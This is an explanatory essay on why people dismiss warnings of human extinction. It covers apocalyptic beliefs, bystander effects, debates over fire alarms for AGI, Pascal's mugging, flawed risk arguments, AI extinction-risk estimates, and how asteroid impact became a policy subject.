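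The researchers first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire about the end of the world. It measures five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much personal influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The participants in the main study were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

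After the questionnaire, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants then said how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

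People who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more danger and were more willing to support extreme action, according to UBC. Those who expected a divine force to end the world were less willing. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and general belief in conspiracy theories.

Some earlier research had suggested that people who expect the end soon care less about the future. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that such people "care deeply" and that what they believe about the end shapes what they want to do. People who felt they had some control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic measures. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they were also more supportive of extreme action to prevent it, which puzzled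 the researchers.

Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause and think the end would lead to something better. The psychologist Uri Lifshin found something similar in five studies of belief in an immortal soul. He told PsyPost that this belief gives people "psychological protection", which helps them accept end-of-the-world scenarios.

The comparison with prophecy may affect a warning in more than one way. A nonreligious listener may laugh at it, while a religious listener may take it seriously and conclude that the outcome is in God's hands. Neither has much reason to support prevention, but ridicule explains only the nonreligious listener's response. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, which reviews research on climate attitudes, describes the evidence on beliefs about the end times as mixed.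 In one study it discusses, young American evangelicals saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than as destruction.

The survey by Billet and colleagues can't show that beliefs about the apocalypse cause people to support or oppose prevention. It also doesn't pass Levy's test, because respondents give up nothing by endorsing martial law in a questionnaire. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people use "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

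### Looking around the room

Whether a warning seems silly depends on how other people react to it. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, 75 percent of students who were alone reported smoke coming into a room, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

The researchers also tested groups of three real participants. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make people cough. If each person had been as likely to report it as someone alone, about 98 percent of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25^3).

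Yudkowsky describes two explanations. People in a group may each feel less responsible and hope that someone else will deal with the problem. They may also be unsure whether there is a problem. Everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Later research suggests that the bystander effect has limits. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could make people more likely to help. In security footage of public violence from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten incidents.

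The footage alone isn't strong evidence against the bystander effect, because with five bystanders, someone will step in 90 percent of the time even if each has only a 37 percent chance of doing so. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence. But anyone can see that a fight is an emergency, whereas smoke under a door could be steam. Most extinction warnings are more like the smoke, since people disagree about whether there is any danger.

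### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that humans can. Some people wanted to wait until AGI was closer before working on making it safe. Yudkowsky replied that no event would ever show everyone that the time had come.

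He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since he could not remember an alarm that had turned out to mean a real fire. Yet people leave the building for an alarm and sit still in the smoke. He concludes that an alarm works by creating common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He thinks people who hesitate in the smoke are afraid of embarrassment, though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire.

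He expected that every sign of AGI would be open to dispute, because even the people closest to earlier inventions had missed the signs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one in 1942.

Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within a certain number of years imagines that everyone else agrees with them, both on that estimate and on what to do about it. If they would then be comfortable acting, uncertainty about AGI was not what held them back. This is a useful test of social pressure, but if everyone else had reached the same estimate and chosen the same plan, that would also be a good reason to be more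 confident in both.

He also imagined skeptics objecting, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation with a human. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. This fits his prediction, though it was fairly likely to come true anyway.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepts what she calls the "fear shame" hypothesis, that people are less cautious when they fear looking frightened, but she doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do.

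Grace thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories they mean that someone in charge wants everyone outside. They also give cautious people a reason they can cite for acting. If you go looking for a fire because you thought you smelled smoke, your housemates may think you are overreacting, but you don't have to justify your worry when an alarm is ringing.

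In her view, groups usually become worried by degrees. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She argues that society has responded to many dangers this way. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. The academy was presumably responding to smaller groups who were already worried. Similarly, a few scientists raised concerns about particular genetic engineering experiments, and more became worried until researchers met in 1975 at Asilomar, in California, to discuss safety. Other scientists opposed them until the end.

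Yudkowsky wants people to act despite the uncertainty, because a clearer signal won't come. Grace instead wants them to keep following the evidence, while allowing for the fact that they and everyone around them are probably acting too calm.

Grace's account seems closer to what has happened with AI. The Quinnipiac poll showed that most Americans now worry about AI as a threat to human survival, although no single event has settled the argument. But her historical examples are less convincing than they look, because most are dangers that people eventually took seriously. A danger that everyone was too embarrassed to mention wouldn't be on her list. Concern that grows gradually may also come too late for people to avoid the danger.

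### Do people dismiss dangers that look like fiction?

The central claim, that people dismiss warnings of extinction because they resemble fiction or failed prophecy, rests mostly on observation. A good test would give two groups the same evidence about a danger, add robots and talk of the apocalypse to one group's version, and compare how many people in each group asked to read more. The closest experiments measured other things and give the claim little support.

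Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. As Good Authority explains, people who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots" and borrow images from popular culture to attract attention. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that public support for a campaign was the same whether the survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. If resembling science fiction made a danger seem silly, the first name should have reduced support. Carpenter concludes that the weapons frighten people and the label makes no difference.

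One nationally representative survey experiment tested pictures much like the ones that bothered Sandberg. Participants saw menacing AIs from films, personal robots, virtual assistants or no picture at all. Some also read a text that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, or as both. The pictures had a detectable effect on support for AI only when combined with a text.

Fiction can also change what people think about the real world. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in government or their sense that they could influence it. The greater willingness to justify radical action is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the separate magisterium, in which people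 keep such stories apart from their beliefs about real life.

*Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, a survey study by Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, found that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risks and more benefits in editing human genes. The survey doesn't show that science fiction caused these views, because people who already had strong feelings about gene editing may have sought out science fiction.

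None of these studies asked about extinction, and a ban on weapons is a much more familiar idea than the end of humanity. Surveys are also a poor way to detect the fear of looking silly in front of others, because someone who would be embarrassed to raise a danger in a meeting may feel no embarrassment about it when filling out an anonymous form at home.

For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its events. Research like this can show how campaigners use science fiction, but it can't isolate the effect on the people they are trying to persuade.

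The phrase "killer robots" seems to affect how the media cover the campaign, according to Carpenter, even though it didn't change public opinion. Sandberg may therefore be right about why journalists choose pictures of the Terminator but wrong about how much those pictures influence readers.

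## When is it reasonable to dismiss a warning of extinction?

Someone who laughs at a warning because it sounds like a film may still be right to ignore it. Nobody has time to investigate every claim that the world is about to end, and there are good arguments for ignoring most of them. The most familiar argument is that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and it hasn't happened.

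### The record of failed predictions

Apocalyptic cults have appeared repeatedly in American history, and some announced a date for the end of the world. When the date passed, many believers became more fervent, and the psychologist Leon Festinger built his theory of cognitive dissonance on such cases. Intellectuals have made bad predictions too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted starvation on a scale that never came. Levy reports that some skeptics think warnings about climate change and AI are just the latest false alarms.

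If people find stories about the end of the world attractive, they will keep inventing and spreading them whether or not there is any danger, so another warning is weak evidence that there is. Levy agrees that this justifies some suspicion.

The record also puts a rough upper limit on how often such warnings are right. Suppose people have heard 100 comparable warnings of extinction and none came true. If each had a 3 percent chance of being right, humanity would have had only about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all, so the true rate is probably below 3 percent. But if each had a 0.1 percent chance, humanity would have survived all 100 about 90 percent of the time. The record is consistent with that rate, and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, so a long list of failures is a better reason to disbelieve the next warning than to leave it unchecked.

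The calculation works even though nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. If such warnings were often right, humanity would probably not have survived 100 of them.

It matters more which past warnings are comparable to the new one. The failure of a prophecy based on the Book of Daniel doesn't help us judge whether a laboratory could build a deadly virus. Levy distinguishes popular prophecies from concerns that many experts share. Relatively few experts found Ehrlich convincing. Almost no expert in the 1970s predicted a new ice age, though skeptics cite this as another failed warning. Most scientific papers from that decade that made a prediction predicted warming. Experts have seldom agreed that something could threaten all of humanity, so there are few comparable failures. If there had been five such warnings, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, humanity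 would have had a 59 percent chance of surviving them all.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warning. Countries banned the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer before the worst happened, so it would be odd to call that warning a false alarm.

When a disaster falls short of extinction, people survive to find out who was right about the warning. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board.

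Before the Challenger disaster, space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing anyone. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per flight, while engineers at the agency thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the clean record was almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

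### Pascal's mugging

Price wants people to remember that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One objection is that this rule seems to let people justify anything by describing a big enough disaster.

Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary notation. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the idea into a dialogue between a mugger who has forgotten his gun and Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that it is rational to bet that God exists.

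The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with double the money, then raises the offer to ten times and then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses every offer, and finds the largest much harder to believe than the smaller ones. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth about one happy day to Pascal. At those odds, the expected gain is 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the one Pascal gives up. Pascal finds no mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet.

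The trick depends on Pascal giving every promise the same probability, however large the promise. If he halved the probability each time the mugger doubled the offer, the expected gain would never grow.

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses research on existential risk instead of magic. If 10^16 people could live in the future, as Bostrom estimates, then lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. A project with almost no prospect of success could then have a stronger claim to funding than every hospital on Earth, unless someone could prove that its chance was zero.

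In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this idea in a letter in 1714. Maximizing expected value makes sense for someone who can make the same bet a huge number of times, because the gains and losses average out. But Monton argues that people live only once, and that someone who keeps taking bets like Pascal's will almost certainly die poor without ever winning one.

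If he is right, people can dismiss any warning whose probability is small enough, but it is hard to say how small that is. Any risk looks tiny over a short enough period. A 1 percent chance of extinction in a century is only about a 1 in 5 billion chance in any given minute. Dividing a risk by cause also makes it look smaller. If there were 10,000 ways for humanity to die out, each with a one-in-a-million chance, a person who ignored each of them would be ignoring a total risk of about 1 percent.

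### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of avoiding the mugging has implausible consequences. In their example, you are on your deathbed when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives you 100 years with a probability of 99.8 percent, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only a thousandth less likely to work. After 50,000 swaps you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

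Every swap looked like a good deal, yet together they cost you a year of life. You have three options:

- You can accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- You can refuse one of the swaps however much the devil raises the prize, which they call timidity.
- You can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is a form of timidity, and it has odd results of its own. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. Changing it so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 otherwise is clearly an improvement. So is a second change, after which a win saves 100,000 people 99 percent of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 changes like this, a win saves 10^1003 people 99 percent of the time and nobody otherwise. If each change was an improvement, the last raffle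 must be better than the first. But a timid person has to say that, for some raffle of this kind, no number of lives could make up for a drop from 10 to 9.9 percent in the chance of saving anyone.

Wilkinson (2020, *In defense of fanaticism*) prefers to accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines someone who can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or give it to research that has a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. His view implies that the research is the better choice. He finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't much trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse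 than one with no risk.

These studies are good evidence that people handle a 1 percent chance badly, but they hardly show that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100 is a mistake. Wilkinson argues, more worryingly, that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He defends this argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

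He also answers the point that each person lives only once. How well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so some long shots can succeed across the whole group even if none ever succeeds for a given person. This answer seems less convincing when the long shot is preventing extinction. If a million people each fund a different unlikely cure, a few of the cures may work, but humanity's survival is a single outcome, with no others to average it with.

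Other philosophers take neither side. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's tickets by saying that people can do without decision theory when it leads to bad results, as they have for most of history. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks rationality may not require either choice.

Most warnings of extinction don't depend on how this dispute turns out. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. A one-in-a-million chance is 10 billion times as large as the one Pascal gave the mugger. By Price's rough estimate, airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, yet safety inspections are considered reasonable. Published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are often several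 percent, and nobody proposes treating a probability that large as zero.

However, a request for money to reduce the risk can still be a Pascal's mugging. Even if the chance of extinction is 5 percent, a $1 million grant might lower it by only one chance in a billion. The grant would still save 8.2 lives on average, at about $122,000 each, without counting future generations. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares such work to voting, which people consider worthwhile even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction the way voters can count other voters, so the donor has to trust the estimate.

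### When the calculation is wrong

At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 for a disaster at a particle collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the argument behind that figure must be far larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking such mistakes into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

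P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk (0.000000001 × 0.999), and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

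The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

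Safety reports can contain errors too. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error in the argument. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument hadn't allowed for survivor selection. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so in this case the error hadn't led the analysis to understate the risk.

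The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed. In the example, if that chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is the hardest number to estimate, but think it would be overly bold to assume it is tiny without further argument.

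The formula might also seem to rule out dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is safe can be completely certain. One reply is that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

Independent arguments can make a low estimate of risk much more believable. In a comment on his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Sandberg estimates that it would take three or four arguments, each 99.9 percent certain, to be confident that a risk is as low as 1 in 7 billion. The chance that three such arguments all fail is one in a billion, and for four it is one in a trillion.

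Allowing for possible errors lowers very high estimates in the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If his argument had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were 10 percent, the overall risk would be about 91 percent. Allowing for errors could move a middling estimate in either direction.

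### Can anyone estimate the risk from AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any published estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and can use physics to work out how often large ones happen. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

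Intuitions about the chance of extinction vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A good track record on ordinary forecasts doesn't show that a forecaster can judge the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing from their track record.

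Skeptics also suspect estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, is a sign of commitment to the cause. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a 0 percent chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upward.

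The way surveys ask about AI may add to this. In a survey of 2,778 researchers by the organization AI Impacts, half put the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but later regretted it, because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

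Grace, who helped lead the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers are worried, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the survey accurately measures researchers' views. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Their answers might also depend on the form of the question, as the public's answers did when the question used odds instead of percentages.

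Even people who publish a p(doom) may have little confidence in it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put his at 10 to 20 percent, but according to Axios he also says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". People also use "doom" to mean different things, including extinction, the collapse of civilization and a loss of human control.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting numbers on risks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Probabilities also let people track how opinion changes as evidence comes in. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45 percent by January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded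 on February 24. Meanwhile, newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. But forecasters of human extinction can't draw on many past cases, as forecasters of invasions can, or find out within weeks whether they were right.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection, which is that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

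The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because everyone could die if they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, because a government should be able to justify limits on freedom to the people affected. Both demands are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. Paying researchers to study a danger restricts nobody, so weak evidence should be enough to justify it. Halting AI development would place a heavy burden on many people, so it should require much stronger evidence.

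Estimates of several percent are therefore too high to count as Pascal's mugging. They may still be badly wrong, but the risk can be too high to ignore even if they probably are. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that 5 percent is about right, and that otherwise the risk is one in a million. Your overall estimate should then be about 0.5 percent, or 41 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the 1 in 10 is made up too. But to ignore the risk, you would have to be almost certain that everyone who estimates several percent is wrong, and a lack of good evidence can't justify that certainty.

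### How much checking does a strange claim deserve?

People usually have to decide whether a warning is worth looking into long before they can estimate its probability. Sandberg suggests in his Oxford Uehiro Centre post that the effort spent checking a claim should be proportional to how likely you think it is to be true, how important it would be if true, and how much future effort checking could save.

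Suppose you hear a rumor that a dam is about to fail. The failure would kill 1,000 people, and you think the rumor has a 10 percent chance of being true. You also hear that a new technology could kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and you give that a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected toll is 100 deaths for the dam and 82,000 for the technology. If an hour of checking would reduce either toll by the same percentage, an hour spent on the technology would prevent 820 times as many expected deaths, even though you think that claim is 10,000 times less likely to be true. The dam may still need checking first, because it could fail tonight.

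Some claims are worth checking even though they are probably false, because checking them saves effort later. Someone who has looked into one prophecy based on an ancient calendar can dismiss the next one in a few minutes.

Sandberg doesn't claim to know where checking should stop. One possible limit is a risk of 1 in 7 billion a year, which meant less than one expected death a year when he wrote, but he notes that anyone who counts future generations would need a much lower limit. He thinks extinction matters enough to justify some effort even on claims that would normally seem too unlikely to bother with, though the effort can be small. It is reasonable to go back to ignoring a warning if an afternoon of checking turns up no plausible way for the disaster to happen and no expert who takes it seriously.

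## How did asteroid impact become a serious policy subject?

In the 1980s, only a few scientists worried that an asteroid might destroy civilization, and for years people laughed at them for raising it. The United States now spends about $300 million a year on the problem. The fullest accounts of this change come from people who campaigned for it, who had reasons to stress both the ridicule they faced and how sensible their cause was.

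### The giggle factor

Campaigners called the laughter about asteroid impacts the "giggle factor". *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events it describes, gives an example. After Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists mocked him, and he reportedly became angry with the official who had arranged the speech.

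People kept laughing at the asteroid threat for years. In November 2000, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers were having trouble overcoming the laughter. Martin France, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, wrote in *Planetary Defense* (2000) that mentioning the subject raised eyebrows, "whether at cocktail parties or congressional budget hearings". Even supporters joked about it among themselves, which they would never have done about epidemics or genocide. In 2003, Stefan Michalowski of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, called this giggle factor the "biggest barrier" to dealing with asteroids (Lyman, 2003, *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*).

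None of them measured the ridicule. Chapman mentions a poll by Paul Slovic, reported in early 1993, in which only 25 percent of the public had heard of the danger. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about it but wary of plans to act, especially military ones. That sounds more like caution than ridicule. The ridicule may have been worst among journalists and officials, who had reputations to protect, as Sandberg's silliness heuristic would suggest.

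### Dinosaurs and a long delay

Astronomers had known about the danger for decades. They found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses Earth's in 1932, and Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about a possible collision in 1941. In the late 1960s, an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what to do about an asteroid heading for Earth, but Chapman says the study led nowhere.

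In June 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published evidence that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in rock that formed when the dinosaurs died out. In *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005), the NASA astronomer David Morrison dates most interest in the danger to this paper. Chapman is less sure that it influenced NASA. Outside advisers also suggested in June 1980 that the agency look into asteroid impacts, and he knows of no evidence that the Alvarezes' work led to the study that followed.

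NASA held a workshop on asteroid impacts in Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981. The participants agreed that civilization faced a small but real risk, and they drafted a 90-page report that NASA never released. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it, rather than that the report was held back because people found the subject laughable.

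Other scientists were wary too, and apparently found it less respectable to warn of a future asteroid impact than to argue that one had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1988, the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison about present-day impacts, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, the two got space for a poster.

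Congress became interested after an asteroid passed the Earth in 1989 and a NASA press release exaggerated how close it had come to hitting. Chapman and Morrison published a popular book that year, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for Representative George Brown. At Brown's request, Dawson added a passage to a NASA budget bill directing the agency to hold two workshops, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on stopping them. The passage, dated September 1990, was close to an argument from expected value. It said that a large impact was extremely unlikely, but that the consequences would be so great that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

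### Two plans and very little money

Morrison chaired the first workshop, which proposed the Spaceguard Survey in 1992. The survey, named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, would use six new telescopes to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide within 25 years. France puts the cost at about $300 million.

An asteroid of that size would probably cause a catastrophe rather than extinction. Chapman explained the difference to a House subcommittee in his *Statement on The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998). An impact large enough to threaten extinction happens about once in 100 million years, a risk he called "nothing to worry about". With today's population, that works out to about 80 expected deaths a year. A mile-wide asteroid hits perhaps once every few hundred thousand years and could kill billions of people, because dust would dim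 the sun and ruin harvests worldwide. Chapman estimated that an American had a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from an impact, the same as the chance of dying in an airliner crash. So the campaigners persuaded Congress to worry about a likelier disaster with survivors rather than about extinction, but a search for mile-wide asteroids would also find the bigger ones.

The second workshop met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. It included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and other supporters of "Star Wars", the plan to shoot down enemy missiles from space. Critics had better reasons than embarrassment for opposing the weapons researchers' plans. The organizers kept reporters out, which made reporters suspicious. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Carl Sagan worried that if people learned to push asteroids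 away from Earth, a "madman" could push one toward it.

NASA printed few copies of the workshop reports and issued no press releases. Chapman attributes this at least partly to the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, also thought asteroid searches would compete with the basic research he favored. NASA bought no new telescopes and, by France's account, spent much less than $1 million on its response.

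In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left black spots as large as Earth, visible through backyard telescopes. Before the last fragment hit, Congress asked NASA for another plan. Shoemaker chaired the new committee, which in 1995 recommended finding 90 percent of the kilometer-size asteroids in 15 years for about $60 million, a fifth of the earlier price. The committee called for only two large new telescopes, plus smaller ones with modern electronic detectors. In August, NASA sent the report to Congress but advised against starting the survey because money was tight, and Congress held no hearings on the report.

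### The summer of two asteroid films

On March 11, 1998, an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028. Colleagues ruled out an impact within a day, but by then the announcement had made headlines around the world. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet heading for Earth, opened in May, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, followed in July. A House subcommittee held its hearing on May 21, between the two releases.

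France lists the films among the reasons for the hearing, along with President Clinton's veto of money for an Air Force mission to an asteroid. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, was also annoyed that NASA had not paid for Shoemaker's plan. According to a NASA memo on the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), he complained that the agency could find $50 million for a satellite to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but not a few million to look for asteroids.

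Chapman told the subcommittee that astronomers had found only about 245 of an estimated 2,000 kilometer-size asteroids, and that at the current rate they would need almost a century to find 90 percent. He believed *Deep Impact* had already earned more than the whole survey would cost. Carl Pilcher of NASA replied that the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year and would find 90 percent within a decade. That was still about $1 million a year less than Shoemaker's committee had recommended, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*

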